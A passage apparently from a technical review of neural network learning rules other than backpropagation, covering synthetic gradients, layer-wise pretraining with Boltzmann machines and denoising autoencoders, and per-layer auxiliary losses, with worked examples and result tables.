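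On fully connected networks, the method slightly beat backpropagation on six of seven image datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback alignment. Fully connected networks do badly on CIFAR-10 with any learning rule, so matching backpropagation on them is a much easier test than matching the 92% that Lin and colleagues' ResNet reached with backpropagation. The method's best results also needed a feedback stream with five to eight times as many connections as the forward stream.

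Depth is the main worry. In one run by Liao and colleagues with four hidden layers, the paths lost their alignment and training diverged. Huh (2026) explains in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the work, that small mismatches compound as feedback passes through the layers. Huh adds that the feedback stream ignores which forward neurons are active for a given image. This does little harm on standard image tests but could matter more on strongly nonlinear tasks.

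### Which layers still wait

Removing weight transport doesn't necessarily remove backward locking, the wait for signals to come back through the layers above.

| Method | Feedback weights | Backward-locked? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | exact copies | yes |
| Sign-symmetry | copied signs | yes |
| Feedback alignment | fixed and random | yes |
| Direct feedback alignment | fixed and random | no |
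| GrAPE | learned | only in its backprop steps |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | learned | only inside each module |
| Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | exact copies or two-way connections | yes |
| Difference target propagation | learned inverses | yes |
| Bern and MIT methods | learned to match | yes |

All of these methods are still update-locked, because each one needs the network's output before any hidden layer can change. Lin and colleagues' method can prepare a layer's feedback while later layers are still running, but the layer can't use it until the output error arrives. The MIT network finishes its forward computation before the feedback stream starts.

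Direct random target projection avoids this wait by sending each layer the label instead of the error, but loses accuracy. When Caillon and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 74.7% accuracy, feedback alignment 71.1%, direct feedback alignment 69.3% and direct random target projection 64.7%.

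## Synthetic gradients from helper models

Unlike the label that direct random target projection sends to a layer, synthetic gradients carry information about what the layers above do with that layer's activations. A small helper model learns which gradients the layer tends to receive for given activations, and predicts the next one before it arrives. Jaderberg and colleagues called a connection that works this way a decoupled neural interface.

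### How the helper learns

With a helper attached to a layer, each training step goes as follows:

1. The layer computes its activations and passes them to the next layer and to the helper.
2. The helper predicts the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations.
3. The layer updates its weights with the predicted gradient, while the next layer is still working.
4. Once the layers above have produced a better estimate of the gradient, the program adjusts the helper to reduce the squared difference between the two.

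In the two-weight network, write a for the hidden activation, w₂ for the second weight and y for the target. The output error is w₂a − y, so the gradient for the hidden activation is

w₂(w₂a − y) = w₂²a − w₂y

With a second weight of 2, the gradient is 4a − 2y, which equals −2 when a is 0.5 and y is 2. A helper that computes c₁a + c₂y is therefore exact when c₁ = 4 and c₂ = −2. If the second weight changes to −2, the correct gradient becomes 4a + 2y, which equals 6 for the same a and y, and c₂ has to change from −2 to 2.

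A fixed local rule fails in one of these two cases. The helper can get both right because its coefficients store information about the second weight. That information is useful only if the helper learns fast enough to track changes in that weight.

Helpers start by predicting zero. Suppose the true gradient is −2 and the program takes one descent step on half the squared difference between the prediction and the true gradient, with a learning rate of 0.1. The helper's coefficients c₁ and c₂ become −0.1 and −0.4, and its prediction for this example moves from 0 to −0.85. The prediction is now closer to the true gradient, but c₁ has moved away from its correct value of 4, so the helper needs varied examples to learn the general pattern.

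A helper model can optionally take the label as an input. Without the label, its best prediction is the average gradient over the possible labels. For example, if targets of 2 and −2 are equally likely when the activation is 0.5, and their true gradients are −2 and 6, the best prediction is 2 in both cases.

Step 4 needs a target for the helper. If the network has only one helper, the layers above it can run an ordinary backward pass and supply the true gradient. If every layer has a helper, no full backward pass takes place. The program takes the gradient predicted for the next layer's activations and passes it back through that one layer:

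target for ĝₗ = Jᵀ ĝₗ₊₁

Here ĝₗ is the gradient predicted for the activations of layer l, and J contains the slopes of the next layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The target is partly a prediction, an approach called bootstrapping. Only the helper just below the last layer learns from the real loss. In a four-layer network whose helpers all start at zero, the first layer doesn't change until the fourth batch, because useful information moves down one layer per batch.

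Training the helpers still requires a backward path, made up of one-layer steps. Each step uses the transposed weights of the layer above, and the machine has to keep a layer's activations until the helper's target arrives. But the layer can update its own weights without waiting for that target, which removes both update locking and backward locking.

### Mixing predicted and real gradients

Bootstrapping comes from reinforcement learning, where a program often has to predict a reward that arrives much later. Monte Carlo methods adjust every prediction towards the final outcome once it is known. Temporal-difference learning bootstraps by adjusting each prediction towards the next one, so it can learn before the outcome is known. Backpropagation resembles Monte Carlo methods because no layer can be updated until the actual loss has been computed.

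A temporal-difference method called TD(λ) blends the two approaches, and Jaderberg and colleagues defined a counterpart for gradients, BP(λ):

ḡₗ = λ Jᵀ ḡₗ₊₁ + (1 − λ) ĝₗ

The first term is the gradient arriving from above, and the second is the helper's prediction. If λ is 1 at every layer, this is backpropagation. If λ is 0 everywhere, the layers use only predictions. If the real gradient is −2, the prediction is −0.85 and λ is 0.5, the layer uses −1.425. Any λ above zero brings back some waiting, because the layer needs a signal from above. Jaderberg and colleagues used only 0 and 1 in their experiments, setting λ to 0 where they wanted to cut the network.

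### Results on images

Jaderberg and colleagues first put a helper model between every pair of layers in small image classifiers. The table gives test error in percent. In the "No gradient" column, the layers below the last one received no gradient from above.

| Network and dataset | Layers | Backprop | No gradient | Helper without label | Helper with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
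| Fully connected, MNIST | 6 | 1.8 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 42.0 | 61.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 15.7 | 38.1 | 19.5 | 16.4 |

Helpers that weren't given the label did worse as the networks got deeper, but those that were given it stayed close to backpropagation on MNIST, where even a 21-layer network reached 2% error. The best of the helpers given the label were linear, like the one in the two-weight example. Replacing the helper with a running average of past gradients gave errors of 9.1% to 19.0% on MNIST, hardly better than sending no gradient, so the helpers must have been using the activations.

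The helper models' predictions were still poor. In a six-layer network with a single helper, the cosine between the predicted and true gradients averaged only slightly above zero. As with feedback alignment, a signal less than 90 degrees from the true gradient can be enough to learn an easy task.

Another experiment tested whether layers could update at irregular times. After each forward pass, each layer of a four-layer MNIST network updated with a fixed probability. At a probability of 5%, backpropagation would deliver an error to the first layer only when all three layers above it took part, or about once in 8,000 passes. With helpers that received the label, the network still trained well at 5%, though more slowly. Without the label, it reached 2% error when layers updated 20% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues write "2% accuracy", but they mean error, since guessing would give 10%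 accuracy.

"Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients" also removed forward locking by adding models that predict each layer's input from the original image. Every layer could then train without waiting for the layers below or above it, and the network again reached about 2% error on MNIST. At test time the layers ran in the usual order. MNIST is a very easy dataset, and layer inputs would be much harder to predict for a task that needs many layers of processing.

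### Results on sequences

The clearest gains were in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. Training usually carries errors back through only a limited number of steps and treats the gradient from later steps as zero. A helper model can predict that gradient instead.

In the Repeat Copy task, a network reads a string of characters and a number, then has to output the string that many times. The researchers made the task longer whenever the network solved it. When errors went back only three steps, the network could handle sequences of up to 5 steps without a helper and 33 with one. The limit rose to 59 when the network was also trained to predict the helper's output three steps ahead.

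On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, networks were trained to predict the next character. A network that carried errors back five steps, with a helper and the auxiliary task, matched an ordinary network that carried them back 20 steps, and it needed 58% of the data and half the time. The differences in final quality were small, though. Ordinary training scored 1.39 bits per character with two steps and 1.34 with 40 (lower is better), and the best result with a helper was 1.33.

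Helpers also allowed two recurrent networks to run at different speeds. One network read a stream of digits and regularly reported how many were odd. The other ran a quarter as often and had to count the threes using only messages from the first. Ordinary backpropagation could update the pair only once every 16 steps. With a helper predicting the slow network's gradients, the fast network could update four times as often and reached its final accuracy in less than half as many steps. The fast network also learned quickly when it received no gradients from the slow one, but its messages left out information the slow network needed.

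These results concern gradients that ordinary training would have delayed or thrown away, so they are weaker evidence for replacing gradients that the program could have computed exactly.

### Convergence, and a different kind of network

The helper and the network learn at the same time, so neither has a fixed target. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates, training still converges to the best solution for linear regression with a linear helper. For deeper linear networks, they proved convergence to a point where the true gradient is zero. Their more general condition is that the helper's error must stay smaller than the true gradient throughout training. This is harder to satisfy near a solution, where the true gradient shrinks towards zero. They did not manage to extend the proofs to particular nonlinear networks.

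A helper that is too simple can also make training stop early. Czarnecki and colleagues give an example with inputs of −2, −1, 1 and 2, all with a target of 0. The model outputs ax + b, the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, and the helper can only predict a single gradient value for all four inputs. At a = 1 and b = 0, the loss is 6. Two outputs should rise and two should fall by equal amounts, so the helper's best prediction is 0. The model then stops changing, although a = 0 would reduce the loss to 0.

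The choice of loss also matters, because a linear helper implicitly treats the loss as a quadratic function of the activations. This suits squared error, but the usual classification loss has gradients that change almost like a step when the classes are easy to separate. Linear helpers had trouble predicting these gradients towards the end of training.

Backpropagation and synthetic gradients produce different networks even when they reach a similar error. Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden layers on MNIST and compared how each layer grouped the digits. With backpropagation, the grouping after nine layers was almost the same as at the end. With a helper between every pair of layers, each layer made a small improvement. The researchers describe the result as several agents looking for a way to coordinate, rather than one network trained with slightly noisy gradients.

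They also found that training became much more stable when the helper's prediction error flowed back into the layer, which encourages activations whose gradients are easy to predict. But the layer then has to wait for the helper's target, even though the helper was meant to let it update without waiting.

### Why interest faded

*Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2020) points out that a helper has to predict one number for every activation. In VGG-13, a standard image network, the first layer produces 224 × 224 × 64 activations per ImageNet picture, so its helper would have to predict about 3.2 million numbers. By comparison, predicting the picture's label means choosing one of 1,000 categories. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a convolutional helper of the kind that Jaderberg and colleagues used took twice as much computation as the largest layer in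 the network.

Helpers also lag behind the layers below them, which change and produce different activations before the helpers receive their targets. Slower learning makes it easier for the helpers to keep up, and Jaderberg and colleagues used a very low learning rate. When Belilovsky and colleagues tried the larger rates normal for convolutional networks, training diverged.

They also repeated the original experiment with a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with synthetic gradients had clearly lower test accuracy than networks trained with their own method, which gives each layer its own classification loss, even though the helpers were of similar size. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to helpers without the label, which did worse in this rerun than in the original paper, possibly because of small differences in the code. Helpers with the label came close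 to their original accuracy but still did worse than the layer-wise losses.

Synthetic gradients worked less well in deeper networks. *Training Neural Networks Using Features Replay* (2018) reports that they diverged on every network it tested on CIFAR-10, all of them ResNets with more than 100 layers. *Decoupled Parallel Backpropagation with Convergence Guarantee* (2018) found that training was very unstable, and sometimes did not converge, when several helpers divided the network. That paper's own method, which uses real gradients from earlier batches, reached 93.4% accuracy with a 110-layer ResNet, compared with 93.5% for backpropagation. *Fully Decoupled Neural Network Learning Using Delayed Gradients* (2019) also says that synthetic gradients learn poorly. The researchers were all promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune the helpers carefully, but their findings agree.

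The evidence for faster training was thin too. Bisong (2017), in *Benchmarking Decoupled Neural Interfaces with Synthetic Gradients*, trained a four-layer network on MNIST for 500,000 steps. Synthetic gradients took about a third of the time (2,497 seconds against 7,290) and reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for backpropagation. But all the layers ran on one graphics processor rather than on separate machines. Oddly, backpropagation took about 15 milliseconds per step in this run but only 8 in a shorter one, where synthetic gradients were only about 1.4 times as fast. We can infer little about large networks from such a benchmark.

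### When a prediction can beat the real gradient

*Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) argues that a synthetic gradient can sometimes be a better estimate than the gradient from backpropagation. Training needs the average gradient over all the data, but backpropagation is exact only for the current batch. Until recently, most researchers treated a synthetic gradient as an inferior copy of the real one, worth using only to avoid waiting.

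Suppose a unit's activations are the same on many occasions, and its gradient each time is either +5 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of +1. Backpropagation passes on whichever value occurs, while a helper that has learned from many such occasions can predict +1 every time.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true average. For an estimate from n independent samples, it is

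(ρ² + ν²)/n + b²

The term ρ² measures the part of the gradient that a unit's own inputs cannot predict, and ν² measures the part that varies with those inputs. The bias b is the estimate's average error, which is zero for backpropagation. A perfect helper reduces ρ² without adding bias.

This helps only if two conditions hold. First, the feedback must be somewhat uncertain, for example because the loss or reward is noisy, units behave randomly, or each unit connects to only part of the layer below and so has incomplete information. Second, a unit's own inputs must be enough to predict its average gradient, so that knowing more about activity in earlier layers would not improve the prediction.

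If the second condition holds and there is no uncertainty, backpropagation is optimal. Zhang and colleagues proved that no other estimate that is correct on average for each set of local inputs has a smaller error. If there is uncertainty, a perfect helper is at least as accurate as backpropagation for every unit and, except in degenerate cases, more accurate for some units.

Real helpers are biased, so they must reduce noise enough to make up for it. In the example, individual gradients are 4 away from the average, so the mean of n real gradients has an expected squared error of 16/n. A helper that always predicts 1.4 instead of 1 has a squared error of 0.16, however much data there is. Backpropagation therefore becomes more accurate than the helper above 100 samples. Zhang and colleagues showed that some mixture of the two is better than backpropagation alone whenever the reduction in noise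 outweighs a bound on the bias. The mixture has the same form as BP(λ), with a separate weight for each unit.

They suggest that earlier tests had disappointing results because they used clean data and deterministic, fully connected networks, which left no uncertainty to remove. This could explain why synthetic gradients failed to beat backpropagation on MNIST, but not why training diverged on ResNets, where inaccurate helpers seem a more likely cause.

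### A case with a 64-fold advantage

Zhang and colleagues also built a network in which the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Its first unit turns each input into a pattern of d features, each either +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible patterns. Several expert units follow. Each uses only k of the features, and its average gradient depends only on those k.

Take d = 10 and k = 4. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but an expert can distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 cases. Each case therefore covers 1,024/16 = 64 patterns. For each pattern, backpropagation estimates the gradient from samples of that pattern alone. The expert's helper can average over all 64 patterns that look the same to it. Averaging 64 times as many independent samples divides the mean squared error by 64, or in general by

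2^d / 2^k = 2^(d−k)

The result holds for noisy feedback, for experts that switch on at random, and for losses that depend on hidden variables. The helpers in this construction learn from the same samples as backpropagation. Simulations with d from 4 to 12 and k from 2 to 4 matched the formula.

The construction favours the helpers, because the first unit has separate parameters for every pattern. In an ordinary network the patterns share weights, so backpropagation also averages out some of the noise across them. The experts' tasks are independent, which guarantees that each expert's own inputs are sufficient. The factor of 64 shows that the advantage can be large, but it isn't an estimate of what a practical network would gain.

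### Noisy rewards and mazes

For a less artificial test, Zhang and colleagues turned MNIST into a contextual bandit, a task in which a program chooses an action and learns only the reward for that action. The program received an image of a digit and guessed its label, earning a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. During training, they flipped the reward 40% of the time, so correct guesses earned a reward 60% of the time and wrong guesses 40%. The network had five layers of 200 units, with each unit connected to only five units in the layer below.

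In the main comparison, mixing in predicted gradients let this network learn from fewer samples than backpropagation needed. It also outperformed a fully connected network of the same size trained with backpropagation. The advantage appeared when rewards were noisy and connections were sparse, as the theory predicts.

A separate run trained the network with equal parts of predicted and real gradient, and measured the gradients directly. After 1,000 steps, the network reached 60% accuracy, compared with 52% for backpropagation. The mean squared error of its gradients was about 18 times smaller, so a large improvement in the gradients produced a fairly modest improvement in learning. Training the helpers on ten fresh batches per step raised accuracy to 82%, but used much more data than backpropagation had.

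In the maze experiments, an agent controlled by a 128-unit recurrent network had to escape from a six-by-six maze or explore all of it, while observing only the neighbouring squares. Predicted gradients helped most when each update used 20 attempts at the maze rather than 40. That fits the theory too, since averaging over more attempts removes some of the noise that a helper would remove. Prediction errors could build up as they passed back through time, so the researchers relied less on the helpers for earlier steps.

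They also tried a small language model with 17 million parameters, replacing 80% of the words it had to predict with random ones. Mixing in predicted gradients gave a lower loss on clean text than backpropagation alone. This run used only 200,000 tokens, and ordinary training text is far less noisy, so the advantage may not carry over to normal training.

Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as proofs of concept and their method for choosing the mixture as rudimentary. Their theory covers the error of a gradient estimate but not the whole course of training, and they don't know how often a unit's own inputs are sufficient in real networks. When they trained helpers for longer and compared the helpers' outputs with the true average gradients, the cosine was 0.5 to 0.6 in the bandit network but only 0.2 to 0.3 in the language model after a brief warm-up, an angle of more than 70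 degrees.

The bandit experiment still needed a backward pass, because the benefit depended on balancing predicted gradients with real ones, and the real ones had to travel down through the layers. Layers could update independently if they used only predicted gradients, but then nothing would correct the helper models' bias at the time of the update.

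## Unsupervised pretraining, one layer at a time

A synthetic gradient still approximates an error from the layers above. A layer needs no such error if it is trained only to model its own input, and from 2006 to about 2011 many of the best deep networks began training this way. Researchers trained the first layer without labels, fixed its weights, trained the second layer on its activations, and so on. Then they adjusted all the layers together, a step called fine-tuning. People who say that deep networks were once trained one layer at a time are referring to this method.

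### Why depth was a problem

Before 2006, researchers rarely gained anything from using more than one or two hidden layers, except in convolutional networks. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example. A network with three hidden layers and random starting weights misclassified more than 89% of randomly rotated handwritten digits with pieces of photographs behind them. Random guessing would misclassify 90%.

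One cause was that errors shrink as they pass back through logistic units, which Rprop worked around by ignoring gradient magnitudes. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so five layers can reduce an error to about a thousandth of its size unless large weights compensate.

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) describes another difficulty. The lower layers have to produce what the upper layers will need at the end of training, and the upper layers have to use what the lower layers will produce by then, but at the start of training neither the final lower layers nor the final upper layers exist. A low training error doesn't prove that the lower layers have learned to produce suitable output, because two large layers at the top can fit the training examples almost regardless of the input they receive.

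### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The first successful pretraining method used restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has visible units, which hold the data (pixels, for example), and hidden units, which learn to represent it. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Two-way connections join visible units to hidden ones, and "restricted" means that there are no connections within either group. Every combination of visible states v and hidden states h has an energy:

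E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and the biases b and c set how readily each unit turns on by itself. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with lower energy are more probable. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on.

Since hidden units don't affect one another directly, the program can update all of them at once from the visible units, and vice versa:

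p(hⱼ = 1 given v) = s(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 given h) = s(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

Training makes the real data more probable. The slope of the log probability with respect to a weight turns out to be a difference between two averages:

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ on data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ when running freely

Each average is the fraction of the time that both units are on. To measure the first, the program sets the visible units to a training example. To measure the second, it updates the two groups of units in turn until the fractions stop changing. Hinton (2024) explains in his Nobel lecture slides, *Boltzmann Machines*, that the difference between the two averages contains all the information about the other weights that is needed to update a given weight. In backpropagation, the backward pass provides this information.

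Running freely takes a long time. Contrastive divergence, a shortcut that Hinton published in 2002, can stop after a single reconstruction:

1. Set the visible units to a training example and update the hidden units.
2. Update the visible units from the hidden ones, which gives a reconstruction of the example.
3. Update the hidden units again.
4. Change each weight by η(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ on data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ after reconstruction).

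Suppose a machine has one pixel, one hidden unit, a weight of 1 and no biases, and the pixel is on in every training example. The hidden unit turns on with probability s(1) = 0.731, so the average on data is 0.731.

In the reconstruction, the pixel turns on with probability 0.731 if the hidden unit was on and s(0) = 0.5 if it was off, which makes 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.5 = 0.669 overall. The hidden unit then turns on again with probability 0.731 when the pixel is on, so both are on with probability 0.669 × 0.731 = 0.489. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by

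0.1 × (0.731 − 0.489) = 0.024

and becomes 1.024. In a machine this small we can also calculate the free-running average, which is 0.475 and gives a change of 0.026. Contrastive divergence isn't always this close, but Erhan and colleagues report that its updates very often have the same sign as the true gradient.

The rule needs no labels and is about as local as a learning rule can be. It changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activities of the two units it connects, as in Hebb's rule, minus the same product after a reconstruction. But it uses each weight in both directions, so a limited form of weight transport remains between neighbouring layers.

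### Stacking them, and what the bound guarantees

One layer of hidden units can't build complicated features out of simple ones. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained one restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, froze its weights, and trained a second on its hidden activations, then repeated the process to add more layers. The resulting stack is called a deep belief network.

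They also gave a reason to expect each new layer to help. Let h be the states of the first hidden layer, and Q(h|v) the probabilities that the frozen weights assign to those states for an example v. Then

log p(v) ≥ Σ Q(h|v)[log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

The two sides are equal at the moment of freezing. After that, Q and p(v|h) are fixed, so training the upper layers affects the right-hand side only through p(h), the probability that the upper layers give to each hidden state. Training the second machine on those hidden states raises the average of log p(h), and therefore the right-hand side.

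Suppose both sides start at −100 and the second machine raises the right-hand side to −95. The log probability of the data is then at least −95, and might be −90. More training could lower the log probability to −92 while raising the right-hand side to −93, but it can never lower the log probability below −100.

The guarantee applies only when the layers are the same size and each new layer starts from the weights of the one below. It also requires the slow, exact training procedure, and Hinton and colleagues say that contrastive divergence "voids the guarantee". Most importantly, the bound concerns how well the network models its inputs, so it doesn't imply that classification will improve. It also doesn't ensure that the lower layers are optimal, since their weights were chosen before the upper layers existed.

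Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. They trained the two lower layers without labels and gave the labels only to the top machine, as extra inputs. After a few hours of training per layer, the test error was 2.49%.

They then fine-tuned the stack with the up-down algorithm. An upward pass picks states for each layer and adjusts the weights that generate each layer from the one above. A downward pass then generates states from the top layer down and adjusts the weights used in the upward pass. This cut the error to 1.39%, and further training with 16,000 more images cut it to 1.25%. The whole run took about a week.

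This fine-tuning didn't use backpropagation, yet its error was lower than the 1.51% of the best fully connected network trained with backpropagation. Each weight change depended only on nearby activity, but the lower layers now responded to signals from above, unlike in the greedy stage, and this almost halved the error. Convolutional networks, which exploit the layout of the image, had already reached 0.95% with backpropagation, or 0.4% when distorted copies of the training images were added.

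### Autoencoders

The building block doesn't have to be a Boltzmann machine. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2007), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, also stacked autoencoders. An autoencoder computes hidden activations y from an input x, and then a reconstruction z from y:

y = s(Wx + b)

z = s(W′y + b′)

Training makes z as close to x as possible. The program then discards the second step and passes y to the next autoencoder as its input. Errors travel back from z to W, but only inside this small block, so the rule is local in the sense used here.

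An autoencoder with as many hidden units as inputs can reconstruct its input by copying it, without learning anything. Vincent and colleagues prevented this by corrupting the input and training the autoencoder to reconstruct the original. The usual method sets about a quarter of the inputs, chosen at random, to zero. To fill in a missing pixel in the middle of a pen stroke, a layer must have learned something about strokes. Each higher layer learns the same way from the activations of the layer below, which are corrupted only while that higher layer is training.

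When trained on patches of natural photographs, ordinary autoencoders learned small blobs or patterns with no visible structure, while denoising autoencoders learned edges at various angles.

Vincent and colleagues compared these methods using networks with three hidden layers, fine-tuned with backpropagation. They also tested the methods without fine-tuning by training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't use backpropagation, on the third layer's activations. The table gives test error in percent.

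| Method | MNIST | Rotated digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on raw pixels | 1.40 | 55.18 |
| Random start, then backprop | – | over 89 |
| Stacked autoencoders, then backprop | 1.40 | 51.93 |
| Stacked Boltzmann machines, then backprop | 1.24 | 47.39 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoders, then backprop | 1.28 | 43.76 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoders, then support vector machine | 0.95 | 39.07 |

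Each MNIST result has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance, but the differences on the harder task could not.

The last row doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which layer-wise training only prepared a network for backpropagation. On all ten tasks that Vincent and colleagues tried, the support vector machine with locally learned features beat the network fine-tuned from the same kind of features. Even a linear classifier's error on MNIST fell from 5.33% with raw pixels to 1.20% with the third layer's activations. Features from random weights made the classifiers worse, so the learning must have mattered.

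This result calls for caution because the comparison changes the classifier as well as the training, and a support vector machine might also have done better on fine-tuned features. Vincent and colleagues chose the networks by their accuracy after fine-tuning, so the choice of settings depended partly on backpropagation. With a different kind of noise and more weight on the damaged inputs, fine-tuned networks again did better on two of the three tasks that were retried. Erhan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning clearly improved classification on several datasets. Still, for small images and three layers, unsupervised local learning produced features good enough to compete with backpropagation.

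### Why pretraining helped

Erhan and colleagues trained networks from up to 400 random starting points to find out what pretraining contributed. Without pretraining, MNIST error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, and they could not train networks with five at all. Pretrained networks had steadily lower error up to four layers and varied much less from run to run, but they got worse at five layers.

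The simplest explanation was that pretraining makes the weights a better size. To test this, Erhan and colleagues measured the sizes of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights with the same distribution of sizes. These did little better than ordinary random weights, as the test errors (in percent) show.

| Starting weights | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
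| Random | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Random, with pretrained sizes | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Pretrained | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The two remaining explanations were that pretraining helps gradient descent find a lower training loss, or that it acts as a regularizer, steering the network towards solutions that work better on new examples. Most of the evidence favoured regularization. In networks with more than one hidden layer, pretraining often led to a higher training loss but a lower test loss. Bengio and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining lowered training error when the top layer had only 20 units, but they had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues trained the same kind of network for longer, pretraining gave a higher training error but still a lower test error.

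Pretraining also made small networks worse, as a regularizer would. An unsupervised layer represents whatever varies most in its input, whether or not it matters for the label. With 800 units per layer, some are likely to help tell digits apart, but with 25, there may be none that do. This is a practical example of Baldi and Sadowski's argument that a deep layer can't find its best weights without information about the target.

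An ordinary regularizer matters less as the training set grows, but surprisingly, pretraining still helped after 10 million distorted digits. Extra training doesn't explain the advantage, because the pretrained networks had 2.5 million unlabelled updates and 7.5 million labelled ones, while the others had 10 million labelled updates. With this much data, a pretrained network with one hidden layer also had a lower training error.

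Erhan and colleagues concluded that the early part of training determines which region of parameter space a network ends up in. As weights grow, the units become more nonlinear and gradient descent has more trouble leaving that region. When they replaced one million training examples at a time, replacing the earliest ones affected the final network more than replacing those in the middle. Fine-tuning hardly altered the first layer's features, even after 7.5 million updates. In these networks, the first layer therefore learned mostly through a local rule, and backpropagation mainly changed the layers above.

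### Why the practice ended

Rectified units removed much of the need for pretraining. A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 whenever it is active, so errors can pass through many active units without shrinking at each one. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) compared rectified units with tanh units, which are related to logistic units. The table gives test error in percent. NISTP is a set of about 82 million distorted characters, and NORB contains photographs of toys.

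| Units | Pretraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | yes | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
| Tanh | no | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |
| Rectified | yes | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
| Rectified | no | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |

On the two larger datasets, pretraining made no real difference to networks with rectified units. It still helped on MNIST, and Glorot and colleagues found that it was useful when labels were scarce and unlabelled data was plentiful.

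Large labelled datasets probably didn't make pretraining unnecessary on their own, although people often credit them with it. Erhan and colleagues' networks, which had logistic units, still benefited from pretraining after 10 million examples.

Other changes replaced pretraining's remaining benefits. Researchers learned to choose the spread of random starting weights so that activations and errors keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was a simpler regularizer. Graphics processors made long supervised runs practical. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, used rectified units, dropout, two graphics processors and 1.2 million labelled photographs, with no unsupervised pretraining.

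Hinton says in his lecture that stacked Boltzmann machines were "like an enzyme" because they helped researchers transition to deep learning and were then no longer needed. But *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) found that pretraining with autoencoders still had a strong effect on fully connected networks for CIFAR-10.

Researchers dropped local unsupervised learning because backpropagation could now reach the same accuracy or better from random initial weights, in one stage instead of two. Nobody showed that the local method had stopped working. However, it had only worked with a few layers and fairly small inputs. In its original form, it also did not make training parallel, because the second layer couldn't start until the first had finished training, even though each layer could update without waiting for those above it.

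### Pretraining today

"Pretraining" now usually means training all the layers together. Language models also learn from unlabelled text before any fine-tuning, and BERT learned to fill in hidden words, much as a denoising autoencoder fills in missing pixels. But these models have a single loss at the output, and backpropagation carries its errors down through every layer. The first layer learns whatever helps the last one predict words, whereas the first layer of a 2006 stack learned only to model its own input.

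The change was already visible in 2015, when *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* used denoising as an extra task during supervised training instead of as a separate stage for each layer. Its method set a new record on MNIST for methods that don't use the image layout.

The success of language models is strong evidence for learning without labels, but not for training layers separately. Some researchers have since returned to label-free objectives for individual layers, while others still train each layer separately but use labels.

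## Giving each layer its own supervised loss

Each layer of a network can learn directly from the labels, without any error from the layers above. Each hidden layer gets a small classifier, called an auxiliary head, that predicts the label from that layer's activations. The gradient of the head's error updates the head and that layer but doesn't pass to earlier layers. The heads are discarded after training, leaving only the classifier on top of the last layer.

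For layer l with head Cₗ and label y, training chooses Wₗ and Cₗ to minimize the average of

loss(Cₗ(aₗ), y), where aₗ = σ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁)

and treats aₗ₋₁ as fixed data. The rule is local given the label, so a layer can update as soon as it has run.

In the two-weight network, if the hidden layer has a head with a single weight of 1, the hidden activation of 0.5 makes the head output 0.5, and its error is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The gradient is −1.5 for the first weight and −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 for the head's weight. The second weight affects neither gradient, so the first weight rises even if the second is −2, in which case backpropagation would lower the first. If training continues in small steps until the head's error is zero, the first weight ends at about 1.29 and the head's weight at about 1.55. The second weight can then also learn to be about 1.55, whatever its starting sign, so the upper layer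 adapts to the lower one without influencing it.

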